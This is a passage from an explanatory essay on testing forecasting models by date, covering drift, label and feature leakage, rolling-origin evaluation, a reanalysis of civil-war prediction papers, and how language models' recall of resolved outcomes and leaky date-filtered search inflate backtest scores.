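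Flexible models also tend to lose more performance on later data, probably because they learn more of the detail specific to the training period. *Drift Happens* includes a test in which models classified pupils in school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. The best convolutional networks, which look for small visual patterns anywhere in an image, were right about 93% of the time on held-out portraits from the last period in their training data, but only 79% of the time on later ones. A small, simple network fell from 69% to 62%. The convolutional networks were still far more accurate on later portraits on average, so a large gap alone isn't a reason to prefer another model. On the most distant years, though, their lead disappeared and all the models were close to chance accuracy.

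A model's flexibility does not reliably predict the size of the gap, however. In the advertising study, the logistic regression had almost the same gap on the Sunday as the two neural networks. Drebin is also a linear model, and its F1 fell by more than a third. It uses a very large number of features, such as the permissions an app requests, which probably contain enough detail for even a linear model to identify a malware family.

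The speed of change also matters, as the comments from March 2020 show. At the other extreme, most of the models in *Drift Happens* that sorted scientific papers by subject had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 and lost only about 0.03 on later papers, even though the record ran from 2000 to 2025. The researchers attribute the small loss to the features, which came from a language model pretrained on a large body of text that already contained most of the vocabulary. The result is therefore less reassuring for forecasting, because some of that text may have been written after the forecast origin.

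The gap between the two tests usually widens as more time passes between training and test, because conditions have more time to change. Accuracy on the school portraits fell as the years between training and test increased. Over a few days, other differences can easily matter more than the time elapsed. In the advertising study, calibration was expected to worsen steadily with each day after training, but for the logistic regression whose training data ended on Saturday, the calibration error was largest on the second day and smallest on the fourth.

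### Why a small gap is weak evidence

Suppose a bank's default model has an AUC of 0.78 both under a random split and on the following year. The random split may have inflated the score by 0.03 while the later year happened to be 0.03 easier to predict, so the matching scores don't show that a random split is safe for the bank's data. Something similar seems to have happened in one of Rubachev and colleagues' loan-default datasets, where the model's error rate fell over the test period even as the data moved further from the training data. They point out that outcomes can become less noisy over time, and that a model trained on data from the later months would have done even better.

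A model's AUC may also drop below its random-split value only after the test period ends. The advertising models matched their random-split AUCs on Monday but had lower AUCs on Wednesday and Thursday. Equal AUCs do not mean that the predicted probabilities are equally accurate, and the logistic regression's probabilities were clearly worse on that Monday than on the random split.

These studies don't show how large the gap between the two kinds of test typically is. Researchers who want to warn others about random splits tend to choose problems where they expect one to mislead, and a comparison that finds no difference makes a less interesting paper. Developers of clinical models have the opposite incentive, because a stable result on later patients makes their model look better. Many datasets are also unsuitable for estimating the gap. Of the 100 that Rubachev and colleagues reviewed, 53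 had no serious defects and were likely to contain drift, but only 15 of those included the dates needed to test for it.

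## Setting up a test by date without using the future

A test by date should imitate real forecasting, where the outcome isn't known until later. Splitting the table at a date doesn't guarantee this, because a row from before the split can have a label that depends on later events, or features that include figures nobody had at the time.

### The procedure

Suppose a team wants to know how well its model would have forecast new conflicts at the start of 2024, with a horizon of 12 months. Its table has one row per country and month, dated the first of the month. The test has six steps:

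1. Fix the forecast origin at 1 January 2024.
2. Keep only the training rows whose outcomes were already known on that date.
3. Choose the model's settings on the most recent of those rows, then refit the model on all of them.
4. Give every country a score, using only features that were available on 1 January 2024.
5. Compare the scores with what happened during 2024.
6. Move the origin forward, for example to 1 January 2025, and repeat all the steps, including the fitting.

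Forecasters call this repetition a rolling origin, or a walk-forward test. Most of the difficulties lie in steps 2 and 4.

### Rows with unfinished outcomes

The label for the 1 June 2023 row records whether a conflict began between June 2023 and the end of May 2024. At the origin, 1 January 2024, five of those months were still to come, so nobody could have filled in the label, and the row must be left out of training. The newest usable row is the one for 1 January 2023, whose 12 months ended the day before the origin. Every country therefore loses 11 monthly rows, from February to December 2023. Li gives the general rule that a row from time s with horizon H is usable at time t only if s + H ≤ t.

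The rule is easy to break because a table assembled today contains all the labels for 2023. Suppose a war began in some country in March 2024. Because of that war, the country's nine rows from April to December 2023 all have the label "yes", and so does its test row for January 2024. The December row has almost the same features as the test row, so training on it practically gives the model the test row's label.

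It is safer to drop every row in the gap, even if its label is already settled. Positive labels can be settled early. If a conflict began in September 2023, the June 2023 row was certain to be positive by January 2024, whereas a negative label for that row could not be confirmed until June 2024. If an analyst dropped only the undecided rows, all the rows left from the last 11 months would be positive, and the model would learn to associate recent conditions with war.

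Tuning needs a gap of its own, because the tuning rows play the part of the future while the team chooses settings. With a 12-month horizon, the dates could be as follows:

| Use | Dates of the rows | Last outcome period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting, while choosing settings | up to 1 January 2021 | 31 December 2021 |
| Tuning | 1 January 2022 to 1 January 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
| Refitting with the chosen settings | up to 1 January 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
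| Test | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2024 |

With long horizons, these gaps exclude years of recent data from training. A US high school predicting which new pupils are at risk of not graduating has to wait about four years for each label, and several year groups attend at the same time. When the school makes predictions for pupils who entered in autumn 2024, the newest group with complete labels is the one that entered in autumn 2020. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024), in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, propose a testing method for such cases that prevents information from leaking between training and test data through overlapping year groups.

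Some analysts make the gap long enough to cover the features as well. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark that uses hourly data such as bicycle rentals, leaves 168 hours, or one week, between neighbouring parts of the record. That is both the longest horizon and the furthest back that any feature goes, so neither the labels nor the features of a test row overlap with the training period. A forecasting test only requires the gap for the labels. Someone making a forecast in January 2024 can look at the news from December 2023, so the test features can include data from earlier months. Removing that overlap makes the test rows less similar to the training rows, but it makes the task harder than the real one.

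The same waiting rule applies when past outcomes serve as features, for instance when a model uses last year's violence to predict this year's. The benchmark TGB tests predictions about networks that change over time. Its standard procedure gives the model the true labels right after each prediction, even when they would not be known until later. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) describes a fix that puts each label in a queue and releases it only once it would be known. The queue makes no difference on the benchmark's trade dataset, because each label is complete before the next prediction is due. It would also make no difference for a conflict table with one row per country each January and a 12-month horizon.

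The fix applies during training and tuning as well as in the test. A model trained with immediate labels learns to rely on them, so if they were withheld only in the test, the test would partly measure the effect of removing them. Tuning under the old procedure would also favour settings that exploit the leak.

### One cut or several

*Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) distinguishes two ways to choose the training rows as the origin moves. An expanding window keeps all the old rows and adds new ones, so a window covering [0, w] becomes [0, w + s] after a step of length s. A sliding window keeps its length and drops the oldest rows, so it becomes [s, w + s]. For monthly rows that begin in January 2005 and a 12-month horizon, the training rows would be:

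| Forecast origin | Expanding window | Ten-year sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2022 | January 2005 to January 2021 | February 2011 to January 2021 |
| 1 January 2023 | January 2005 to January 2022 | February 2012 to January 2022 |
| 1 January 2024 | January 2005 to January 2023 | February 2013 to January 2023 |

With a single cut, the team would fit the model once, at the start of 2022, and use it for all three years. By 2024 its newest training row would be three years old. This is the right test for a model that users will leave unchanged for years, as some hospitals and banks do, but it is too harsh on one that is refit every January.

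A rolling origin also tests the model under more varied conditions. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) notes that a single origin can miss seasonal shifts and changes in level or trend. It also reports that most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series, because it uses the whole history. There is a strong reason to keep older data when events are rare. At the rate quoted earlier for new mass killings, a ten-year window covering 168 countries contains only about 24 positives.

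Drift can be such a reason. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) also cites evidence that expanding-window tests overestimate a model's error, and that sliding windows gave better estimates in an empirical comparison. The overestimate is probably because the average includes forecasts from the earliest origins, when the model had few rows to learn from. Analysts can reduce it by starting the test later. For short series, they can also let the window expand to a reasonable length and then slide.

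### Which past rows to use for tuning

The most recent rows before the test period are the most useful ones to train on, but they also seem a sensible choice for tuning because they resemble the test period most closely. Cai and Ye (2025) studied this conflict in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, using the industrial datasets that Rubachev and colleagues had assembled. The standard split for those datasets uses the oldest rows for training, the next ones for tuning and the newest for testing, so the model never trains on the rows just before the test period.

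Cai and Ye kept the tuning and test rows the same and changed only the lag between the training rows and the test period. Removing the lag improved the scores of three neural networks by 1.62% on average. The gain was largest, at 2.19%, for a network that makes predictions by looking up similar training rows, which makes sense because its predictions can only be as current as those rows. The choice of tuning rows mattered less. When the tuning rows lay about as far from the training rows as the test rows did, scores were 0.59% better than when they lay much closer.

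Cai and Ye recommend training the model on the newest rows before the test and tuning it on older ones, which reverses the usual order. Across 11 kinds of model, this improved scores by 2.18% over the standard layout. Choosing the tuning rows at random from the whole period before the test gave a similar average gain of 2.17%, but the results varied far more between runs. Their standard deviation was 154% higher than with the standard layout, compared with 17% higher for the recommended layout.

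Cai and Ye used the random split only to divide the past into training and tuning rows, not as a test, where it can badly mislead. All the scores come from the same later test rows, so the improvement from the random split is a real gain in forecasting.

Refitting on all the past rows after tuning, as in step 3, should give much of the same benefit, although Cai and Ye did not compare their layout with a refit. Neural networks are harder to refit because developers usually use the error on the tuning rows to decide when to stop training, and that error is no longer a reliable guide once those rows join the training set. Some lag is also unavoidable with a long horizon. In the conflict example, the newest training row is a year old even after refitting.

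### Preparing the data on all years at once

Before fitting a model, analysts use the data to fill in missing values, rescale features and choose which features to keep. If they do this on the whole table and split it by date afterwards, information from the test years has already influenced the model.

How much leakage raises the AUC depends greatly on which step leaks. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared 600 pairs of correct and leaky versions of the same models, using eight datasets and random splits. Using the test labels to help choose features raised the AUC by 0.019 on average. Replacing a category with its share of positives, calculated partly from test labels, raised it by 0.024, even though Sharma had assigned the categories at random and they contained no information. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set raised it by 0.015. Rescaling features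 with averages from the whole dataset, or filling missing values with its medians, changed the AUC by about 0.001 or less.

The steps that inflated the AUC used test labels or copied test rows, while the harmless ones used only the features. The amount of inflation also depends on how many rows go into each calculation. In another experiment, with logistic regression, random categories inflated the AUC by 0.059 when each category had about two rows and by 0.006 when it had fifty. With two rows, a test case's own label makes up about half of the category's average, so the feature nearly reveals that label.

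Sharma's near-zero results may not hold for tests by date. If a feature such as income rises over the years, an average that includes the test years gives the model information about later incomes. Researchers can prevent this with little extra work by calculating the averages, fill-in rules and feature choices from only the training rows, then applying them unchanged to the test rows.

### Four papers on civil war

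The worst documented case of this error in conflict research involves missing values. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) examined claims that complex models such as random forests predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. They found 124 possibly relevant papers from January 2016 to May 2021, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the predictions on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, and those four were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models. All four appeared in leading journals of political science and international relations.

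Muchlinski and colleagues published the first of the four in 2016. They tested a random forest on years after 2000, using a separate dataset with 19 outbreaks of civil war. Over 95% of the values in that dataset were missing, which the paper didn't mention, and 70 of the model's 90 features had no values at all. To fill the gaps, they combined the training and test rows and estimated missing values from the other columns, including the outcome. This gave each test row values typical of training rows with the same outcome, so its features revealed what the model was supposed to predict.

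The leak helped the random forest more than the other models. In the training data, for example, the filled-in values for the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy fell into narrow, separate ranges for war and peace. A random forest can isolate a narrow range with two splits, while a standard logistic regression can only raise or lower the predicted risk steadily as a feature increases. Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with simulated data containing one feature and one outcome. The more values they deleted and filled in this way, the more accurate the random forest appeared.

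Two later papers, by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and by Wang (2019), reused the filled-in training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had published. Kapoor and Narayanan went back to the original data, filled the gaps without mixing training and test rows, and recalculated the AUCs:

| Paper | Best complex model, as published | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, as published | Best logistic regression, corrected |
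|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Logistic regression did better than the complex models in two of the three papers. In Wang's paper, the complex model's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Wang had used cross-validation, which mixes earlier and later years. When Kapoor and Narayanan instead tested Wang's models on the years after 1988, logistic regression scored 0.80 and the complex model scored 0.77.

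Colaresi and Mahmood's paper is the most instructive for tests by date because they split the data correctly, training on years before 1988 and testing on later ones. But someone had filled in the table's missing values before the split, so the features on both sides already contained information about the outcomes. Checking only the dates of the rows would not have revealed this problem.

Kaufman and colleagues made a different error in the fourth paper, from 2019. Their features included other databases' records of whether a civil war had begun or was under way in the year being predicted. With these features, their best model had an accuracy of 99.0%. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed such features and replaced some others with the previous year's values, its accuracy was 97.4%, slightly below the 97.5% achieved by repeating each country's outcome from the previous year. These figures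 are accuracies, so they can't be compared with the AUCs from the other three papers.

Earlier critics of the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues had missed the problem with the missing values. Wang's paper was a comment on it, and *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, by Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, identified other errors, including that the published performance came from the same data used to choose the model. Muchlinski and colleagues replied to both critiques in 2019 with revised code, but Kapoor and Narayanan found that it still contained the faulty step for filling in missing values.

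The corrected figures also have weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan don't endorse testing a model on data with 95% of the values missing, so the 0.64 is a poor estimate of how well random forests predict civil war. The test sets were also small, and one paper outside the four had only 11 outbreaks in its test set. The reanalysis shows that the published evidence for a large advantage was wrong, but it doesn't settle whether a complex model with better data could beat logistic regression, or by how much.

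### Features from after the forecast origin

War records from other databases obviously reveal the outcome once someone points them out, but many features that stand in for the outcome are harder to spot. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted whether patients would be diagnosed with high blood pressure, using as a feature their use of blood pressure medicine, which is a strong indicator of that diagnosis.

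Hospital diagnosis codes cause a similar problem on a larger scale. Staff usually assign them for billing after the patient has left, and the codes don't show when a doctor made the diagnosis, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes a patient admitted with unexplained abdominal pain who turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. Only the abdominal pain is known on the first day, but a model that predicts death from the final codes also has the shock and the cardiac arrest among its features.

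Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, measured how much such features can inflate a result. They used data on 32,593 enrolments at the Open University to predict, week by week, whether a student would pass the course. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.715 when it used only information recorded by day seven. When they deliberately added records from later in the course, the AUC rose to 0.967. Later coursework submissions and grades alone raised it to 0.962, so nearly all of the inflation came from them.

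Without leakage, the best model after eight weeks had an AUC of 0.860. The leaky model had a higher AUC after only one week. A result like that should make an analyst suspicious, since even a very good early forecast should not beat a later one made with far more information.

The order of operations can cause this kind of leak. Suppose an analyst adds up each student's clicks over the whole course and then keeps only the rows for day seven. Each remaining row is dated day seven, but its click total includes clicks made after that day. To prevent this, Lê and colleagues remove all records after the cutoff from every source table before joining the tables and calculating totals. Their program also logs the latest date used in each group of features and stops if that date falls after the cutoff.

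A check on dates only works if the dates show when the information became available. The Open University data record when a student submitted an assignment but not when the grade came out. Lê and colleagues assume that the grade was visible on the day of submission, which probably gives the model some grades too early. They also divided students at random, so the 0.715 measures performance on other students from the same period, not on next year's students. A forecasting test needs both a sound cut by date and uncontaminated features. Colaresi and Mahmood made a sound cut, but their features were contaminated. This study has no cut by date, though its features are clean apart from the grades.

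Future information is harder to notice in figures that agencies later revise, because the dates on them are correct. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* used insurance claims, among other data, to forecast COVID-19 cases. Claims take time to arrive, so the figure for a given day keeps changing for weeks afterwards. A test that uses the final figure for 1 November gives the model information that no forecaster had on 2 November.

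The solution is to store every version of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database with an "as of" function that returns the figures as they stood on a chosen date. Its developers use this function to build and train their own forecasting models. Old versions are needed for training as well as testing. If recent figures are too low at first because some claims arrive late, the missing claims will affect a model trained on final figures in the same way as a real fall in cases.

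Few conflict databases make old versions this easy to use. A team without old versions can leave out the most recent months of any feature that changes a lot after publication. This loses some information but reflects the delay forecasters face. For example, the Early Warning Project's sources appear late, so a test of its model that treated the previous year's data as available from 1 January would be too generous.

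Careful record-keeping can expose many of these errors. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions that requires researchers to justify their features, their separation of training and test data, and their choice of test set. They report that it would have revealed the leak in each of the four civil war papers. But readers can't verify the answers without the code and data, and a researcher who has overlooked a leak may unknowingly give wrong answers. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list of leakage and related errors covered 648 papers in 30 fields.

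### Choosing among models on the same test years

A team can follow all these rules and still let the test years influence its choice of model. Suppose it tries 20 models on 2021–2024 and publishes the best result. If all 20 have a true AUC of 0.75, and chance typically moves each measured AUC up or down by 0.02, the best measured AUC will average about 0.79. This assumes the errors are independent, but models tested on the same rows tend to do well or badly together, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

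Neunhoeffer and Sternberg demonstrated an extreme version of this with artificial data. They created 2,000 rows with a random outcome and 90 unrelated features, so no model could have a true AUC above 0.5. When they tuned a random forest and tested it on the same rows, the AUC was far too high. On 500 rows not used for tuning, it was close to 0.5. They found the same pattern in the civil war data of Muchlinski and colleagues using average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. It was 0.43 on the data used to build the model but 0.07 when they trained the model on 1945–1989 and tested it on 1990–2000.

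With a rolling origin, a team can choose a model on earlier dates and test it on later ones. It could compare its 20 models on forecast origins from 2015 to 2020, choose one, and run only that one on the origins from 2021 onward. The six years of outcomes used for the comparison would then be unavailable for the final test, which is a real drawback when each year has only a few positives.

Even a single run on the final years isn't completely free of hindsight, because the researchers lived through them. Someone who designs a model in 2026 knows that a pandemic began in 2020 and that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and may include features that nobody would have thought of in 2019. No check on the data can detect this influence. Publishing forecasts before the events avoids the problem, but the team then has to wait for the outcomes.

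### The same country or borrower on both sides

A cut by date usually leaves the same units in training and test. In a conflict dataset, for example, nearly every country in the test rows also appears in the training rows. Whether this is a fault depends on how people will use the model. An early-warning system will forecast for the same countries next year, so it is legitimate for the model to use what it learned about each of them. A bank that scores first-time applicants will have no earlier rows for them, so a test full of existing customers will make its model look too good. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise count such overlap as leakage unless the claim is about cases related to the training data in the same way.

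Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, measured the effect of the overlap on several datasets. When he split the data by date, with the earliest 80% of records before the cutoff, 95% of hard drives and 75% of mortgages had records on both sides. He then scored the same test rows with two models, one trained on earlier rows from the tested drives or loans and the other only on rows from different ones. The two training sets matched in their numbers of positives and negatives. The overlap raised the AUC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages. Under a random split, the increases were 0.045 and 0.061, so splitting by date removed only part of the effect.

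These increases probably overstate what a model can legitimately gain from training on other rows from the same unit. In this experiment, every row of a drive that eventually failed counts as positive, including rows from long before the failure. A training row from before the cut can therefore carry a label that depends on a failure after it, which is the same mistake as using the June 2023 row in the conflict example. A model that recognises the drive can then predict its outcome from that label. Drives are also easy to recognise, since a classifier in a separate test could tell almost perfectly whether two records came from the same drive.

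Hendel's experiment on predicting whether sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would begin within 12 hours followed the stricter rule. When training included randomly chosen hours from the tested patients' stays, the AUC rose by 0.151 for a model that filled gaps with each patient's last measured values. When training included only earlier hours whose 12-hour outcome was already known, the AUC fell by 0.007, which could be due to chance.

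Despite the second result, knowing the unit can help with other data. In these data, a patient's record ends when sepsis begins, so every earlier hour with a known outcome is negative, and recognising the patient gives the model no positive label to copy. But wars recur in the same countries, and a country's history is among the best predictors available. A test by date should let a conflict model use that history as long as the outcomes were known at the forecast origin.

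If a model will be used on new borrowers or patients, the test must exclude everyone it tests from the training rows, as well as splitting the data by date. Leaving them in can also lead a team to choose the wrong method. When Hendel's sepsis model was tested on randomly chosen hours from patients who were also in the training data, filling gaps with the last measured value seemed to improve its AUC by 0.163 over leaving the gaps unfilled. On patients the model had never seen, the improvement was 0.046. A bank that lends to both existing and new customers can run the test both ways and report an AUC for each group.

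## Testing language models on questions already resolved

The precautions described so far depend on the analyst choosing which rows a model learns from. But a language model's developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text, which may include the outcomes the analyst wants it to forecast.

This makes splitting the questions by date much less useful. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, used language models to forecast whether fighting in five countries would escalate over the next 14 days. They assigned the earliest 60% of each country's cases to training and tested on the latest 40%, which run from late 2023 to early 2026. This split limits what a fitted model can learn, but it has no effect on what the two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, had already learned. Their published training cutoffs are December 2023 and October 2023, so most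 of the test cases happen to fall after them. If someone repeated the test with a 2026 model, its training text could cover most of the outcomes.

### The as-of date and the training cutoff

A language model may recall an answer instead of forecasting it if the question resolved after the as-of date but before the model's training cutoff. The as-of date is the question's forecast origin. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data include little or nothing.

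Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, give an example from a set of dated financial facts in which a model must assume that today is 31 May 2023 and predict US inflation for June 2023, choosing from 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. The official figure, 3.0%, came out in July 2023. GPT-5 has a published cutoff of September 2024, so its training data include more than a year of text that could mention the figure. A correct answer from GPT-5 is therefore almost no evidence that it can forecast inflation, whereas a model whose training data ended in April 2023 would have to forecast the figure.

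A model can learn the answer to a question from training data that never mentions the question. If the question is how far inflation will fall by June 2023, a 2024 article that mentions the figure in passing is enough. Deleting the figure from the model wouldn't be a general solution, because it is legitimate evidence for a question with an as-of date in September 2023.

### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

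The easiest remedy is to tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date, as that prompt does. Qian and colleagues tested this instruction on 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and interest rate decisions. They measured accuracy after excluding numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would be about 27% accurate.

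Adding a date to the prompt cut the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. When the prompt set the date to 31 December 2020 and asked for Intel's closing share price at the end of January 2021, GPT-5 labelled its answer a prediction of an unknown outcome and chose the correct price, $55.51.

Analysts could instead prompt a model to label each fact as known or unknown, then drop the questions about known facts. GPT-5 labelled as unknown 46% of the facts from the period its measured knowledge covered, but it answered 75% of these correctly. Its accuracy on facts from after that period was 33%. Dropping only the facts it labelled as known would therefore have left many questions it could answer from memory.

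### Published cutoffs are an unsafe boundary

Another approach is to use only questions that resolved after the model's published cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked published cutoffs using 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. For each model, it estimated the month when accuracy stopped falling and settled at a lower level.

GPT-6-Astra has a published cutoff of 30 April 2026, but its accuracy didn't fall to the lower level until June. Resampling the questions almost always gave the same estimate. For GPT-5.6-Sol, which has a published cutoff of 16 February 2026, the best estimate was also June, although resampling gave dates as early as March. GPT-5.6-Sol may well have learned the outcome of a question that resolved in April 2026, even though its published cutoff makes that question look safe to use.

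The published and measured dates matched for some other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, for which both were June 2026. A single date can still hide differences between subjects. Haiku 5.5's accuracy on economic and policy facts didn't fall to its lower level until August. "Cutoff" can also mean either the limit of a model's reliable knowledge or the end of its training data, and only the latter is useful for ruling out recall. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data.

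A published cutoff can also be much too late. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, about two and a half years before its published cutoff. Testing it on wars or elections from 2022 may still be unsafe, because it may have learned more about those than about monthly share prices.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs mainly to warn users about outdated answers. The date may cover only the main training data, while the developer goes on collecting examples of preferred answers for later training. Companies also add hidden instructions to their chatbots. Claude's reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues consider the release date a strict upper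 limit on what a model could know, apart from instructions added later. Testing only on questions that resolve after release is therefore much safer, but leaves few questions for a new model.

### Search results from after the as-of date

Many forecasting systems let the language model search the web because it needs recent news to forecast well. In tests on old questions, researchers usually limit the search engine to pages from before the as-of date. These filters are unreliable, so information about the outcome can reach even a model whose training ended before that date.

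El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested search engines' date filters on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question and used a language model to rate how much information from after the cutoff date each page revealed. Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%.

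One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a missile database first published in 2017 and updated with launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always help. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

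El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leaked information affects forecasts, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong hints or the answer itself. The usual effect is probably smaller, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received the leaky pages without the dozens of clean ones that a real search would also return.

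In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided both problems by comparing complete search results from before and after the outcome. Starting in September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions. After the markets settled, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions with date filters on. The filtered results virtually stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of questions, depending on the service. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with results saved before the outcome, and scores of 0.137 and 0.080 with the filtered results from two of the services.

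Later events can also affect which old pages a search engine returns. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, pages about US politics ranked highly, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Saving old copies of web pages therefore isn't enough if today's search engine ranks them. Tao and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it saves the search results themselves.

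### Estimating how much recall flatters a score

If some recall is unavoidable, researchers at least want to know how much it improves a model's score. They usually check by comparing scores on questions that resolved before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026) that this check can't separate recall from the legitimate benefit of recent knowledge. Training data that ends in January covers more of the background to a March election than to a December one, so a model trained on it should forecast the March election better even without leakage.

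One study tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training cutoffs. Measured by Brier score relative to a crowd of human forecasters, four models still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061. The usual check for leakage would have wrongly indicated it in all four.

Suppose a model has a Brier score of m on questions from before its cutoff, and would have scored m₀ without recall. The inflation is B = m₀ − m. The test measures m but not m₀, which could be anything from m to 1, the worst possible score. If m is 0.15, B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range. Zhang and Stadie therefore use outside information, in one of two ways.

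The first method relies on a known training cutoff. It assumes that outcomes from after the cutoff can't leak, and that recall of outcomes stops abruptly at the cutoff while the benefit of recent knowledge fades gradually. A sudden worsening of the score at the cutoff then measures leakage, but only for questions that resolved close to that date.

The second compares the model with another whose training data contain none of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, and the clean model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same mix of questions. The clean model's change of 0.03 estimates the effect of less recent knowledge. The other 0.03 of the tested model's change is leakage, so its adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.17. This assumes that both models benefit equally from recent knowledge. A weak clean model may hardly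 benefit, which makes the leakage look larger than it is.

Even partial recall of an outcome can greatly reduce a model's squared error. Suppose a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that did happen, a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement that perfect recall would bring. In general, moving a share w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. For a given w, the error therefore falls most for outcomes to which the model would otherwise have given a low probability.

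Zhang and Stadie checked their estimates by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of it on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents per question improved it by 0.063. The cutoff method gave an estimated jump of 0.052 for the copy with the leaks, roughly twice the average leakage of 0.024, and no significant jump for the other copy. One reason for the overestimate was that 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no", which also made that copy lean towards "no" on later questions and worsened its scores there.

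Among current models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump at its cutoff, December 2025. The jump was 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) compared with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes. Compared with two unrelated models, it was only 0.034 and not significant. GPT-5.5 probably recalled some outcomes, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

None of the five models compared with a matched clean model showed significant leakage. The smallest effect these tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. The four models that Tao and colleagues ranked differed by only 0.027 in Brier score, so leakage too small for these tests to detect could still change which model ranks first.

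### Checking the date of every claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, February 2026) describes another method, which looks for leakage in the explanation a model gives for its forecast. A program divides the explanation into separate claims and searches for the earliest date on which each could have been public. It also reruns the forecast with different combinations of claims to estimate how much each one affects the result. The leakage rate is the share of the total effect that comes from claims dated after the as-of date.

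Their forecasting system, TimeSPEC, uses the same kind of check to remove leaked claims, searches for older evidence to replace them, and bases its final forecast on the question and the approved claims. On 1,942 old questions, adding the check to date-filtered search cut leakage from 13.1% to 1.8% for Qwen3.5-35B. The model's accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, fell from 85.4% to 83.9%. For two other models, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

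Removing leaked claims made much more difference on some specialised tasks. The scores below are for Qwen3.5-35B. Each task has its own scale, on which 1 is the best possible score. A random ranking of shares would score about 0.5.

| Task | Leakage, search only | Score, search only | Leakage, claims checked | Score, claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 73.3% | 0.724 | 12.2% | 0.613 |
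| Basketball salaries | 61.7% | 0.889 | 12.8% | 0.695 |
| US Supreme Court decisions | 32.5% | 0.835 | 5.9% | 0.818 |

The share task had an as-of date of 1 December 2019, before the public knew about COVID-19, so knowledge of the pandemic was a great advantage. Court decisions depend more on precedents and arguments that were already available. Zhang and colleagues use the drop in score to measure how much of the original performance came from contamination. This is probably too simple, because the check can also remove legitimate claims by mistake.

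An explanation free of leaked information doesn't prove that the forecast is free of it either. The model that makes the final forecast was still trained on text about later events, which can affect its number without appearing in the explanation. GPT-5's answer about Intel was exactly right, even though it included a statement that the model didn't know the outcome. The low leakage rates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because TimeSPEC removes claims using much the same check that produces the rates.

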